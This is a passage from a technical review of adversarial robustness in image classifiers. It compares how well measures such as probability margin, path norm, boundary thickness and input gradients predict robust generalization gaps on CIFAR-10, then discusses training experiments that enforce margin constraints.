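These results all concern clean accuracy. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) looked for measures that predict the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the network, the training method, the optimizer and five other settings, and measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

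None of Kim and colleagues' measures is an instance-space margin. The closest are boundary thickness and the probability margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the robust gap. A positive value means that networks scoring higher on the measure tend to have larger gaps. The last column covers only comparisons between networks with similar training loss under attack.

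| Measure, on training images | All networks | Similar training loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Path norm (a measure of weight size) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Size of the loss gradient at the input | −0.42 | −0.35 |

In the first row, networks with larger margins on attacked images had larger gaps between robust training and test accuracy. This is weaker evidence against margins than it looks, because the correlation comes partly from how the gap is calculated. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, while none exceeded 65% on the test images. A network that classifies attacked training images confidently has high robust training accuracy, and so usually a large gap. Among networks with similar training loss, the correlation nearly disappears.

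Boundary thickness predicted the gap well only among networks trained with standard adversarial training, the method Yang, Khanna and colleagues used when they proposed the measure. Adding networks trained with TRADES and a related method removed the correlation.

The loss gradient was the most consistent measure, and networks with smaller gradients tended to have larger generalization gaps. This seems to conflict with the idea that smoothness around the training images improves robust generalization, although high confidence alone also shrinks the gradient.

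### From correlation to constraint

A correlation across networks doesn't show how deliberately enlarging the margin during training would affect test accuracy, because some other setting may affect both. The competition's stricter score guards against this only for the settings it includes.

Averages over many networks can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN under many combinations of settings and concluded that "No measure is robust." In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) showed that changing the optimizer can be enough to change how a measure behaves. They trained a 50-layer network on Fashion-MNIST and tracked its path norm as they added training images. With one optimizer, the norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily. With another, it fluctuated around 0.1, although test error barely differed. Dividing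 the norm by the output margin did not help.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to adversarial training, because its networks got their margins from ordinary training settings. Von Berg and colleagues found that class stability and test accuracy rose together with width, but the benchmark varies much more than width, and across its networks the average input margin hardly predicts accuracy. But a weak correlation across different designs doesn't prove that enlarging one network's margin is useless. Yan and colleagues improved accuracy that way, though only when they rewarded the smallest margins.

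Experiments that change how a network is trained are therefore more informative. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) added two penalties to the training loss, one for output margins below 1 and one for predictions that change when an image gets mild noise or blur. A 50-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.6% to 91.1%, averaged over three runs. But noise and blur also act as data augmentation, and neither penalty requires the label to stay constant throughout an ε-ball.

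Stutz and colleagues came closer to testing a constraint along the manifold. They trained networks on images that an attacker had altered only in realistic ways. On the artificial letters, where they knew the manifold exactly, test error fell markedly, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller but still significant on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold with a generative model. On Fashion-MNIST the benefit almost vanished, but it returned when the attacker shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the images instead of using the generative model.
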